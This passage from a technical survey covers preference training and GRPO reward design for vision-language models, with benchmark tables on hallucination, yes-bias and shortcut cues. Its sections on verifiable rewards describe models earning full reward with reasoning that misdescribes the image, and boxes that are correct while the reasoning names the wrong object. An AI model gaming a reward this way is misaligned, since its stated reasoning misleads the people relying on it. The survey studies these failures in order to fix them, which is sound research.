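| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 18.1 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
| DPO | 11.5 | 69.9 | 78.0 |
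| mDPO | 14.9 | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| Three random images | 16.7 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| MISP-DPO | 11.5 | 71.2 | 79.0 |

Here mDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both models, whereas Wang et al. and Pesaran zadeh et al. found the opposite. The training data may be one reason. The two answers in each RLHF-V pair are identical outside the corrected segments, so ordinary DPO may already learn more from them than from Silkie's separately written answers.

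The settings may matter more. Li, Wang and colleagues trained mDPO with its original $\beta$ of 0.1 but used 0.5 for their own method, which they found did worse on MMHalBench at 0.1. They also describe mDPO's second image as coming from a diffusion model, although the published version uses a crop.

The MISP-DPO paper also compared other ways of choosing the images. Excluding random images, MMHalBench rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged only from 11.5% to 13.5% across the four versions with three wrong images. Most of these versions included at least one image from MISP-DPO's selection, so the comparison provides little evidence about crops or generated images used alone. Three wrong images worked better than one or two, and five lowered the HallusionBench score.

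On the newer Qwen model, MISP-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was about one point on two benchmarks and nothing on the third.

### Questions about a set of images

If the input contains several images, reordering them can change the right answer without any image being edited. When two photographs swap places, "Describe the second image" has a different correct answer, and a description of the other photograph is a natural rejected response. Across many orders, each description is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

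Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026), in *S2H-DPO*, build pairs for sets of images at three levels of difficulty, with 20,000 examples each:

- At level 1, the question names one image, as in "What is the color of the car in Image 2?". The other images are distractors. The rejected answer is one that the model got wrong, which may happen because it confuses the images.
- At level 2, the model must combine several named images. It judges whether people in different photographs are related, or does arithmetic with the numbers of objects in artificial pictures.
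- At level 3, the model has to find the image itself, as in "Caption the image containing a peacock".

The arithmetic questions come closest to making the answer depend on the image. A program places the objects and records the counts, so the correct answer is known, and random choices of objects and operations make the answer hard to guess from the question alone.

Level 3 does much less to prevent shortcuts. The chosen response is a caption of the peacock photograph. The rejected response comes from a captioning model that isn't told which image to caption, so it usually summarises the whole set or stays generic. A text-only model could often pick the right answer because the question mentions a peacock and the chosen response concentrates on one, while the rejected response covers several scenes. Shukla and colleagues also discard the quarter of pairs whose answers are most similar. This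 removes rejected answers that happen to be right, but it also removes pairs that are hard to tell apart from the text alone. Using a caption of a distractor image as the rejected response wouldn't solve the problem, because that caption wouldn't mention a peacock. The question would have to identify the image by position, or by a detail that neither caption repeats.

They report that their method outperforms MIA-DPO, an earlier method that trains only on level-1 questions, with a larger advantage on harder tasks and no drop in single-image performance. The two methods also create rejected answers differently, so the difference in question levels may not explain the whole advantage.

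### What the anchor does without the image

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured how much preference training raises an answer's probability when the image is missing. For each answer they tracked two log-ratios, one with the image and one without:

$$R = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v, q)}, \qquad B = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

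Suppose the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −20 with the image and −26 without it, so the image adds 6. After training, the values are −15 and −20, so $R = 5$ and $B = 6$. The answer has become more likely both with and without the image, but the image now adds only 5.

When Chen and Li trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V, the gain for chosen answers was larger without the image than with it. The image therefore contributed less to these answers after training than before.

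Their baseline wasn't plain DPO, however. It included a margin term,

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v, q)}\right)$$

which is mDPO's anchor with $\delta = 0$. It compares the model in training with the reference model, and both receive the image. Despite the name, it measures no margin between two answers or two images. Because it rewards any increase in the chosen answer's probability, including one that comes from wording, it may have caused part of the text-only gain that Chen and Li observed.

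To counter that gain, they add a separate penalty on $B$:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta B)$$

The margin term makes the chosen answer more likely with the image, and the penalty makes an answer less likely without it. Together they resemble an image-contrast pair in which the second image is missing. Chen and Li report that the penalty lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHalBench by 27%, using 5,700 pairs. But a missing image is easy to detect, so the model could satisfy the penalty by becoming less confident whenever there is no image, without making more use of the images it does receive.

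### Crops, covers and generated images as cues

The same weakness can affect any pair whose second image looks artificial. Suppose a model learns to lower the log-probability of every token by $\varepsilon$ when it notices a crop, a covered area or the texture of a generated picture. The margin in $L_{\text{img}}$ is then

$$\beta\, \varepsilon\, |y_w|$$

Length can't decide the label in an image-contrast pair, but it increases the effect of an image cue. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a 100-token answer gets a margin of 0.5, while an eight-token answer gets 0.04. A drop of about 5% in each token's probability is enough to lower the loss on a 100-token description to 0.47, whatever the description says.

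LPOI's images carry the clearest marks, because the model could rank the whole list by the size of the covered area without knowing which object lies underneath. Removing the red circle barely changed Idefics2-8B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which was 5.0% with it and 5.3% without it, a difference of one answer in 300. But the covered area was present in both runs. OViP compares real photographs with pictures generated from the model's own wrong answers, so visible differences between real and generated images could also reveal the label. Re-Align avoids most such marks by taking both images from the same collection.

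Benchmark results give indirect evidence on whether models rely on these marks. The test pictures contain no covers or red circles, so a model that had only learned to react to altered images should do no better on them. But adding cropped images to DPO and the anchor lowered Bunny's rate of hallucinated descriptions from 40.3% to 27.0%. The crops must therefore have changed how the model responds to ordinary pictures too, but it doesn't necessarily read them better and may partly have learned to mention less.

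The result with standard augmentations suggests the opposite. These alterations come from MoCo v2, a method for training vision encoders, and are meant to create similar images, so the chosen answer should often still be true of the altered picture. Yet Bunny's rate fell to 32.3%, lower than with unrelated photographs, for which the answer is almost always false. Part of the benefit from image pairs evidently doesn't depend on the label being right.

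A direct check would be an image-only test, the counterpart of the text-only test. Developers would train a classifier to predict which of the two images is the original, without the question or the answer. High accuracy would show that a cue is available, but not that the VLM uses it. To test that, they could crop or cover a part of the picture that is irrelevant to the answer. A model that reads the image should stay about as confident as before.

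A better design gives each image its own correct answer. An editor removes one plane from the photograph, and the data then contain two comparisons. "There are four planes" should be more likely with the original, and "There are three planes" should be more likely with the edited version. Suppose the model merely distrusts edited pictures, which adds $c$ to the first margin and subtracts $c$ from the second. The combined loss is

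$$-\log \sigma(c) - \log \sigma(-c)$$

The loss is lowest at $c = 0$, where it equals 1.39, and rises to 1.63 at $c = 1$, so distrusting edited pictures makes it worse. The cancellation depends on the two answers being about the same length, because a shift in every token's probability adds up over the answer. Pairs of minimally edited answers, such as "four" and "three" in the same sentence, meet this condition.

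## Yes/no questions and the habit of answering yes

A model can get half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right by giving the same answer every time. Many VLMs have a yes bias, which is a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the image shows. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B on six benchmarks, which pair nearly identical questions or images whose correct answers are opposite. On three of the benchmarks, the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was correct only about half the time.

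### Where the habit comes from

The habit of answering "yes" probably comes partly from the training questions. People who write questions about a picture tend to ask about things they can see in it, so the correct answer is usually "yes". In VQAv1, an early dataset of questions about images, the answer to questions that begin "Do you see a..." is "yes" 87% of the time, according to *NaturalBench* (2024). Wadhawan and colleagues report that affirmative questions also predominate in LLaVA-665K.

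A question can also presuppose an object that isn't in the image. If the image shows four planes and the question is "What colour is the fifth plane?", the model has to contradict the question to answer correctly. It gets little practice at this if its fine-tuning data contains few such corrections.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence for the training-data explanation tentative, and they found a contributing cause inside the model. In the last eight of LLaVA's 32 layers, much of the attention goes to fixed text that carries little information and precedes the image. Moving that attention to the image and the question reduced the share of "yes" answers, and on one benchmark it more than doubled the share of pairs with both answers correct. Moving it to the question alone worked better than moving it to the image alone, so the model seems to underuse details of the question as well as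 the picture. Training data could still be the original cause, since training also shapes where attention goes.

### Measuring it

*HallusionBench* (2023) defines a simple measure, the number of "yes" answers minus the number of questions whose correct answer is "yes", divided by the number of questions. Correct answers cancel out, which leaves

$$d = \frac{\text{false "yes"} - \text{false "no"}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

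Suppose "yes" is correct for 50 of 100 questions and a model gives 25 false "yes" and 5 false "no" answers. It says "yes" 70 times, so $d = (70 - 50)/100 = 0.20$. A second measure is the share of wrong answers that are "yes", here 25 of 30, or 83%.

POPE, the most common test of this kind, consists of 9,000 questions about whether particular objects are in a photograph. It has three equal subsets, each with three "yes" and three "no" questions per image. The "no" questions name absent objects, which are chosen at random in the first subset, because they are common in the dataset in the second, and because they often occur alongside objects in the picture in the third.

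Papers often report POPE as an F1 score, which treats the two answers differently:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts correct "yes" answers, $FP$ false "yes" answers and $FN$ false "no" answers. On a balanced set of questions, a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7, and one that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0. If two models each get 85 of 100 balanced questions right, the one with 12 false "yes" and 3 false "no" answers has an F1 of 86.2, and the one with 3 false "yes" and 12 false "no" answers has an F1 of 83.5. A shift towards "no" can therefore lower F1 even if the model makes no more mistakes than before.

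POPE also inherits errors from COCO's object labels. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels and found that the errors are uneven across POPE's subsets and that fixing them changes the ranking of models. The correction matters most for strong models. *SpecLook* (2026), a method for deciding when a model should examine an image more closely, produced 234 single-view answers that were wrong under POPE's labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, and another 41 were to questions that *RePOPE* had removed as ambiguous.

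In *NaturalBench*, each group combines two questions with two similar images. For the planes, it might look like this:

| Question | Photograph of four planes | Photograph of two planes |
|---|---|---|
| Are there four planes? | Yes | No |
| Are there two planes? | No | Yes |

A model completes the group only if all four answers are correct. One that always says "yes" gets two of the four right but never completes a group. Coin flips complete one with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, or about 6.3%. More generally, a model that ignores the image and says "yes" with probability $p$ completes a group with probability

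$$p^2(1-p)^2$$

At $p = 0.9$, the expected group score is only 0.8%. Such a model could raise it to 6.3% by guessing "yes" and "no" equally often, without any improvement in visual perception.

The benchmark has 7,600 items in 1,900 groups of four. About three quarters of the items are yes/no questions and the rest are multiple choice. People answered all four items correctly in 92.1% of groups. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 67.3% of individual items correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got all four right in about 20.5% of groups ($0.673^4$), but it did so in only 12.7%, as one would expect if it often repeats an answer. Among the closed models tested, GPT-4o got all four right in 39.6% of groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47.3% and OpenAI's o3 in 55.1%.

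### Equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no"

For the yes/no questions in VaPR, Wadhawan and colleagues sampled equal numbers with "yes" and "no" as the correct answer. GPT-4o then expanded each short answer into a full sentence and wrote a rejected response giving the opposite answer. For a question about whether a man would score a touchdown, the chosen response is "No, the man would not score a touchdown" and the rejected one is "Yes, the man would score a touchdown."

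The equal split matters because polarity would otherwise predict the label, as these hypothetical sets of 100 pairs show:

| Chosen response is "Yes" | Chosen response is "No" | Best guess without the image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | Always "Yes", right 80% of the time |
| 30 | 70 | Always "No", right 70% of the time |
| 50 | 50 | Either answer, right 50% of the time |

DPO responds strongly to such an imbalance. Suppose training shifts every answer towards "no", so that the log-ratio of "no" rises by $s$ relative to that of "yes". If a share $q$ of the pairs has "no" as the chosen response, the loss from this shift alone is

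$$-q \log \sigma(\beta s) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-\beta s)$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta s) = q$. When 70% of the preferred answers are "no" and $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum is at $s \approx 8.5$, which multiplies the odds of "no" by almost 4,800. Real training stops far short of this shift, but the loss keeps pushing the model toward it. With an equal split between "yes" and "no", the best uniform shift is zero.

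The split also balances length. A sentence with "not" is usually a word longer than its opposite, so the chosen response is longer than the rejected one when "no" is correct and shorter when "yes" is correct.

As with length, a dataset with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers can still contain a cue. If questions that begin "Is there" had 40 correct "yes" and 10 correct "no" answers, and questions that begin "Would" had the reverse, the first words would predict the correct answer 80% of the time. The paraphrasing can also introduce wording differences that act as cues. In one pair, the chosen response says that no people are "shown in the picture" and the rejected one says that people are "visible in the image".

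Asking the same question about two images that have different answers removes the first of these cues. *NaturalBench* trained models on half of its benchmark, which has this structure, and tested them on the other half. GPT-3.5, trained on the questions and answers without images, stayed at chance, whereas the same kind of training raised it well above chance on several older benchmarks. Training with the images improved LLaVA-1.5 by about 9 points and GPT-4o by about 10.

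### Scores after training on VaPR

The table gives the NaturalBench group score and POPE F1 before and after DPO on all 30,000 VaPR pairs, which also cover the other task types.

| Model | NaturalBench before | NaturalBench after | POPE before | POPE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.7 | 14.5 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.9 | 18.2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.3 | 25.7 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
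| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 | 32.5 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 26.3 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 32.8 | 86.3 | 86.9 |

The NaturalBench gains are consistent but small, at about 63 of the 1,900 groups for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 15 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wadhawan and colleagues found all six gains statistically significant when they repeatedly compared the models on random halves of the benchmark. That test accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not between training runs. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost half a point on POPE, or roughly 50 answers, which is too few to interpret given the errors in the labels.

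The gains depend on the rejected responses. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered every model's NaturalBench score, even though those responses had the same balance of "yes" and "no". Qwen2-VL-2B's score, for example, fell from 24.3 to 15.1.

Like POVID, other preference datasets helped LLaVA-1.5-7B less. The model scored between 12.6 and 13.5 on NaturalBench after training on HA-DPO, SIMA, CSR or RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V also lowered its POPE score to 78.9. LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on crowdworkers' comparisons, scored 7.8 on NaturalBench, barely above chance.

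### Better perception or a new bias

Before training on VaPR, the models answered "yes" too often on NaturalBench. After training, some answered "no" more often than "yes". LLaVA-1.5-13B showed this most clearly and also had the largest gain. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning.

Better perception can't account for all of it. "Yes" is correct for exactly half of NaturalBench's yes/no questions, so a model that read every image correctly would say "yes" half the time. By the formula for $d$, a model that says "no" more often than "yes" must give more false "no" than false "yes" answers. It is now biased toward "no", though possibly less than it was biased toward "yes" before. The cause is unclear, since the equal split in VaPR does not reward favouring "no" on every question.

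A rising group score doesn't show how much perception improved, because the score also rises when a biased model starts answering "yes" and "no" more evenly. Gains on multiple-choice benchmarks, where "yes" isn't an option, suggest that perception improved somewhat.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to questions about whether two photographs show the same animal. Let $H$ be the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct and $F$ the share when "no" is correct. Let $z$ be the function that converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Then

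$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

$d'$ measures how well the model tells the two cases apart, and $c$ measures its bias, which is negative when the model favors "yes". For an unbiased model, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a $d'$ of 2 to 84%.

Suppose a model has $H = 0.95$ and $F = 0.50$, which gives $d' = 1.64$, $c = -0.82$ and an accuracy of 72.5%. If training changes these to $H = 0.70$ and $F = 0.13$, accuracy rises to 78.5%, but $d'$ is almost unchanged at 1.65. The model has only become more likely to answer "no". If training instead produced $H = 0.90$ and $F = 0.20$, $d'$ would rise to 2.12, a real improvement in sensitivity.

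*NaturalBench* includes a similar check, which counts an answer as "yes" only if the probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by some threshold. If the gap is 0.8 for the photograph of four planes and 0.4 for the photograph of two, "yes" is the more probable answer for both, but a threshold of 0.6 separates them. When the evaluators set the threshold for each group so that half of the answers were "yes", LLaVA-1.5-13B's score rose from 14.4 to 49.7 and GPT-4o's from 40.5 to 75.6. Part of the rise comes from the task becoming easier, since random guessing then gets a whole group right one time in six. But models evidently detect many differences between images that their answers don't show. If VaPR improved perception, this adjusted score should also rise after training.

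### Questions that assume an object

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to separate errors of perception from errors that the question induces. For each photograph, they chose an object that is present, an unrelated object that is absent, and a plausible object that is absent. To find the plausible one, they scored how much more often each candidate occurs with the objects in the picture than chance would predict:

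$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

They added up the positive scores for each candidate and chose the highest-ranked one that automatic checks found to be absent. In a baseball scene, the present object was a bat, the unrelated one was a statue and the plausible one was a baseball cap. Three questions ask directly whether each object is there. A fourth asks what logo appears on the cap, and a correct answer has to say that there is no cap.

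These are the percentages of correct answers for the half of the benchmark with objects from COCO's labels:

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
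| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

Khayatan and colleagues infer from the first two columns that the models recognize objects well enough, and attribute the drop in the third to learned associations. Some of that drop could still come from visual errors, because a plausible absent object may resemble one in the picture, as a cap resembles a batter's helmet. The last two columns give a cleaner comparison because the absent object is the same and only the question changes. The Qwen models may also have an advantage, because Qwen2-VL-7B was used to help decide which objects were absent.

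To train models against false premises, the team built preference data for HalluVL-DPO. They generated about 27,000 pictures from captions and lists of objects to leave out, then checked the pictures with a detector. The model to be trained answered questions about the pictures and was given hints about which objects were present. Its answer with a correct hint became the chosen response, and its answer with a misleading hint became the rejected one. The prompts include questions with true or false premises, direct questions about objects, and requests for descriptions. For some questions with true premises, GPT-5-mini wrote a rejected response with a wrong detail, much as GPT-4o did for VaPR. Removing these edited pairs lowered scores on all the benchmarks in the comparison.

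Giving a hint to only one side of each pair left a length cue in the descriptions. For Qwen2-VL-7B, chosen descriptions averaged 95 tokens and rejected ones 185, and training on these descriptions alone shortened the model's captions by more than 70%. Giving the two sides opposite hints brought the averages to 106 tokens for chosen descriptions and 103 for rejected ones.

Training on 20,000 of the pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on false premises from 5.9% to 83.5%. Giving more weight to pairs whose answers differ clearly in meaning raised it to 84.7%. The table also includes $d'$ and $c$, calculated from the published scores for present objects and plausible but absent objects across both halves of the benchmark.

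| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Present object (%) | Plausible absent object (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 94.9 | 58.5 | 1.85 | −0.71 |
| HalluVL-DPO | 87.4 | 76.5 | 1.87 | −0.21 |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 84.3 | 81.3 | 1.90 | −0.06 |
| Only pairs with the clearest contrast (9,000) | 74.7 | 89.0 | 1.89 | +0.28 |

On direct questions, the model became much less inclined to say "yes" but hardly better at telling present objects from plausible absent ones. Consistent with this, POPE accuracy fell slightly with HalluVL-DPO, from 87.6% to 86.6%. The model in the last row, trained on the pairs with the clearest contrast, now leans towards "no". Khayatan and colleagues explain that these pairs more often have a denial as the chosen response.

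Results on questions with premises are more encouraging. CP-Bench has 750 questions with true premises and 750 with false ones. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B accepted 88.0% of the true premises and rejected 19.2% of the false ones, for a $d'$ of 0.30. After HalluVL-DPO, it accepted 75.3% and rejected 63.4%, for a $d'$ of 1.02. So the model had learned to check premises against the picture, as well as becoming more sceptical. But it also denied or declined to describe about a quarter of the objects that were there, twice as many as before.

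## Rewards for visual reasoning when only the final answer is checked

If a question has a known answer, such as a number, a multiple-choice option or an object's position, a program can check the model's response and score it. This score, called a verifiable reward, requires no preference pairs, learned reward model or AI judge. Developers use verifiable rewards mainly to train VLMs to reason by writing out intermediate steps before the final answer. The program normally checks only the final answer and the format, so a model can earn the full reward even if its steps misdescribe the image.

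### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-R1, a language model for reasoning, helped make popular in 2025. The model writes $G$ answers to the same question, and the program gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $R_i$. The answer's advantage compares its reward with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Let $\rho_i$ be the answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. GRPO maximises

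$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where clip keeps $\rho_i$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good answer earns nothing more once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. The last term penalises drifting away from the reference model.

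Suppose the image shows the four planes again, and the question is whether they can fly in two equal groups. The model writes four answers:

| Answer | Count | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are four planes, which makes two groups of two. Yes. | Right | 1 | +1 |
| There are six planes, which makes two groups of three. Yes. | Wrong | 1 | +1 |
| There are five planes, which can't be split evenly. No. | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
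| There are four planes. One leads, and the other three can't be split evenly. No. | Right | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the answer that counts six planes gets the same advantage as the sound one, +1. All four answers begin with "There are". The first update changes the score of each possible next word in proportion to the sum of the advantages of the answers that use it. That sum is 0 for "four", +1 for "six" and −1 for "five", so this group makes the model more likely to count six planes.

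Over many groups, training still favours accurate descriptions over false ones if they lead to correct answers more often. Suppose responses with the right count reach the correct final answer 90% of the time, and those with a wrong count do so 50% of the time. The average reward is then 0.4 higher for the right count. If the question asked for the count itself, a wrong count would earn no reward, so the choice of questions partly determines how much the model learns about the image.

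Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If one answer in five is correct, its advantage is +2 and the others get −0.5 each. That answer may be the only one based on a proper reading of the image, or it may be a lucky guess. If all answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Training with blank and random images

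In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much GRPO depends on the training images. They used it to train Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 geometry problems in four ways: with the original data, with blank images, with random images from the dataset, and with the original images but without the conditions and question in the text. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematical reasoning benchmarks, all with their images and text intact.

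| Training data | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No GRPO training | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Original images and text | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| Original images, text removed | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Training with blank images gave the 3B model half of the normal gain and the 7B model 86% of it. The 7B model did best with random images, but the tables don't include variation between runs, so the 0.7-point lead may be chance. Blank images were also nearly as good as real ones with two other training sets. Across three datasets and two model sizes, real images gave the higher average in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

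Training on blank images works because some answers are still correct. Before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems without seeing the figures. With five answers per problem, up to 40% of groups would contain at least one correct answer to reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of these answers are soundly reasoned from the text, and they suggest that GRPO mainly strengthens reasoning that the language model already has.

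The trained models do use images at test time. With blank test images, the accuracy of the 7B model trained on the original data fell from 53.52% to 30.68%. But GRPO had raised its accuracy by 2.6 points with the real images and by 1.5 points with blank ones, so more than half of the improvement appears even with blank images. Results suggest the same pattern on MathVerse, a benchmark that varies how much of a problem's information is in the text. The 7B model gained 5.0 points on the version with the most text, and between 0.8 and 1.9 points on three versions that rely more on the figure.

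These findings come from mathematics, where much of the work is reasoning in words. Even the models trained on CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered shapes, were tested on mathematics. GRPO might depend more on the training images in tasks that involve finding or counting things.

### Correct boxes with the wrong object

In visual intention grounding, the model has to locate an object that meets a need, such as a bucket when the request is for something to hold soapy water. The usual reward is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.33.

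In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied "thinking drift", where the model's box is correct but its reasoning points to a different object. They detected drift from the object label that the model outputs with its box, not from the reasoning text. They rebuilt an existing method, UniVG-R1, and tested the model on 10,000 questions before and after 500 steps of training with box rewards. The share of correct boxes (IoU of at least 0.5) rose from 61.4% to 62.7%, and the share of questions with a correct box but a wrong label rose from 4.0% to 5.0%.

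Training corrected 539 boxes, but 85 of them (15.8%) came with a wrong label. Before training, 6.5% of correct boxes had a wrong label. The newly corrected boxes probably belong to harder questions, which could explain part of the difference. However, the published counts imply that in 144 other cases the model had both the box and the label right before training but only the box right afterwards.

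Their remedy, Rita, adds two rewards. One measures how well the reasoning $T$ supports the reference answer, whose tokens are $a_1, \dots, a_L$. The program keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its answer with the reference answer and averages the probabilities that the model gives to those tokens:

$$R_{\text{think}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, T, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The other reward connects this score to the box that the model actually drew:

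$$R_{\text{cons}} = (\text{IoU} - 0.1)\, R_{\text{think}}$$

Suppose two answers have the same box, with an IoU of 0.8. The first answer's reasoning is about the bucket and has an $R_{\text{think}}$ of 0.9, while the second's is about a sponge and has 0.6. The box reward is 0.8 for both. Rita's two terms bring the totals to 2.33 and 1.82, so GRPO now gives the first a higher advantage.

Sun and colleagues report the share of test questions on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B gets both the box and the label right. The "uncommon" questions describe unusual uses, such as standing on a chair to change a bulb.

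| Rewards, in addition to format | Common uses (%) | Uncommon uses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box overlap | 61.4 | 54.4 |
| Box overlap and $R_{\text{cons}}$ | 61.2 | 54.0 |
| Box overlap and $R_{\text{think}}$ | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| All three | 63.7 | 56.5 |

The consistency reward helps only together with the thinking reward. It is also a weak penalty, because the two terms still add up to $0.9\,R_{\text{think}}$ when the box misses the object completely. Drift, calculated by subtracting the published scores, fell from about 6% of questions after 100 steps to about 5% after 500. UniVG-R1 ended at roughly the same rate with box rewards alone, although the two models began from different fine-tuning.

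A model could raise $R_{\text{think}}$ by guessing the usual object for a task. For example, "bucket" is a good guess for soapy water even without seeing the image. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards don't ensure that the reasoning uses cues from the scene.

### Rewards for each step

Another approach checks the intermediate steps against reference steps. In *H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026), each step has a sub-question, a sub-answer and a bounding box around the evidence. The score for matching the model's step $i$ to reference step $j$ is

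$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{sim}_q + \text{sim}_a + \text{IoU}}{3}$$

where $\text{sim}_q$ and $\text{sim}_a$ measure how similar the sub-questions and sub-answers are in meaning. If the reference step has no box, the score averages the two text similarities. Valid steps can come in different orders, so the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Dividing that total by $\max(m, n)$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of model and reference steps, gives $S$. The reward is

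$$R = \alpha R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} \max(0,\ S - \gamma)$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a minimum standard for the steps. Good steps therefore add no reward unless the final answer is correct, and a correct answer with poor steps gets only the format reward.

Peh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on synthetic examples of such steps and compared several rewards. The H-GRPO+ version first matches steps in a fixed order and later allows any order. The overlap columns give the average IoU of the evidence boxes. For RoboSpatial, this average covers the questions about spatial configuration.

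| Training | RoboSpatial accuracy (%) | Overlap | CV-Bench accuracy (%) | Overlap | EmbSpatial accuracy (%) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer and format only | 69.38 | 0.268 | 68.95 | 0.264 | 49.04 | 0.275 |
| H-GRPO without the box term | 72.23 | 0.275 | 69.22 | 0.265 | 49.04 | 0.278 |
| H-GRPO | 70.81 | 0.279 | 69.33 | 0.281 | 51.51 | 0.308 |
| H-GRPO+ | 67.82 | 0.289 | 69.79 | 0.290 | 52.34 | 0.318 |

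On CV-Bench and EmbSpatial, models with better evidence boxes were also more accurate. On RoboSpatial, the model with the best boxes had the lowest accuracy of the four, and the most accurate model was trained without the box term. Within each benchmark, the correlation between box overlap and a correct answer was between 0.15 and 0.19 on CV-Bench and EmbSpatial, and slightly negative on RoboSpatial. Even the best boxes overlapped the reference boxes only loosely.

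To test whether the boxes matter to the answer, the team covered the regions H-GRPO+ had marked and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell by 10.9 points on RoboSpatial, 20.3 on CV-Bench and 15.2 on EmbSpatial. The marked regions evidently contain useful information, though covering equally large areas elsewhere would show how much of the drop comes from hiding any part of the image.

This reward penalizes extra steps, since adding three useless steps to three good ones doubles the divisor and halves $S$. False details may lower the score less. The text similarity comes from Sentence-BERT, which compares whole sentences, so "There are six planes" may score almost as high as "There are four planes". If the similarity is 0.9, with a matching sub-question and an IoU of 0.8, the step scores 0.90 instead of 0.93. Comparing numbers and object names exactly would catch these errors.

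### A perception stage before reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Before Reasoning*, train image description and reasoning one after the other. Their model, PeBR-R1, first learns to write an image description, reasoning steps and an answer in a fixed format. A perception stage then rewards only the description and the form of the output:

$$R_1 = 0.4\, r_{\text{clip}} + 0.4\, r_{\text{keyword}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{length}}$$

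The first term comes from FG-CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The second is the share of reference keywords that the description contains. A stronger VLM supplied these keywords, which cover objects, numbers, attributes and positions. The reasoning stage comes next and uses the reward $R_2 = 0.9\, r_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$.

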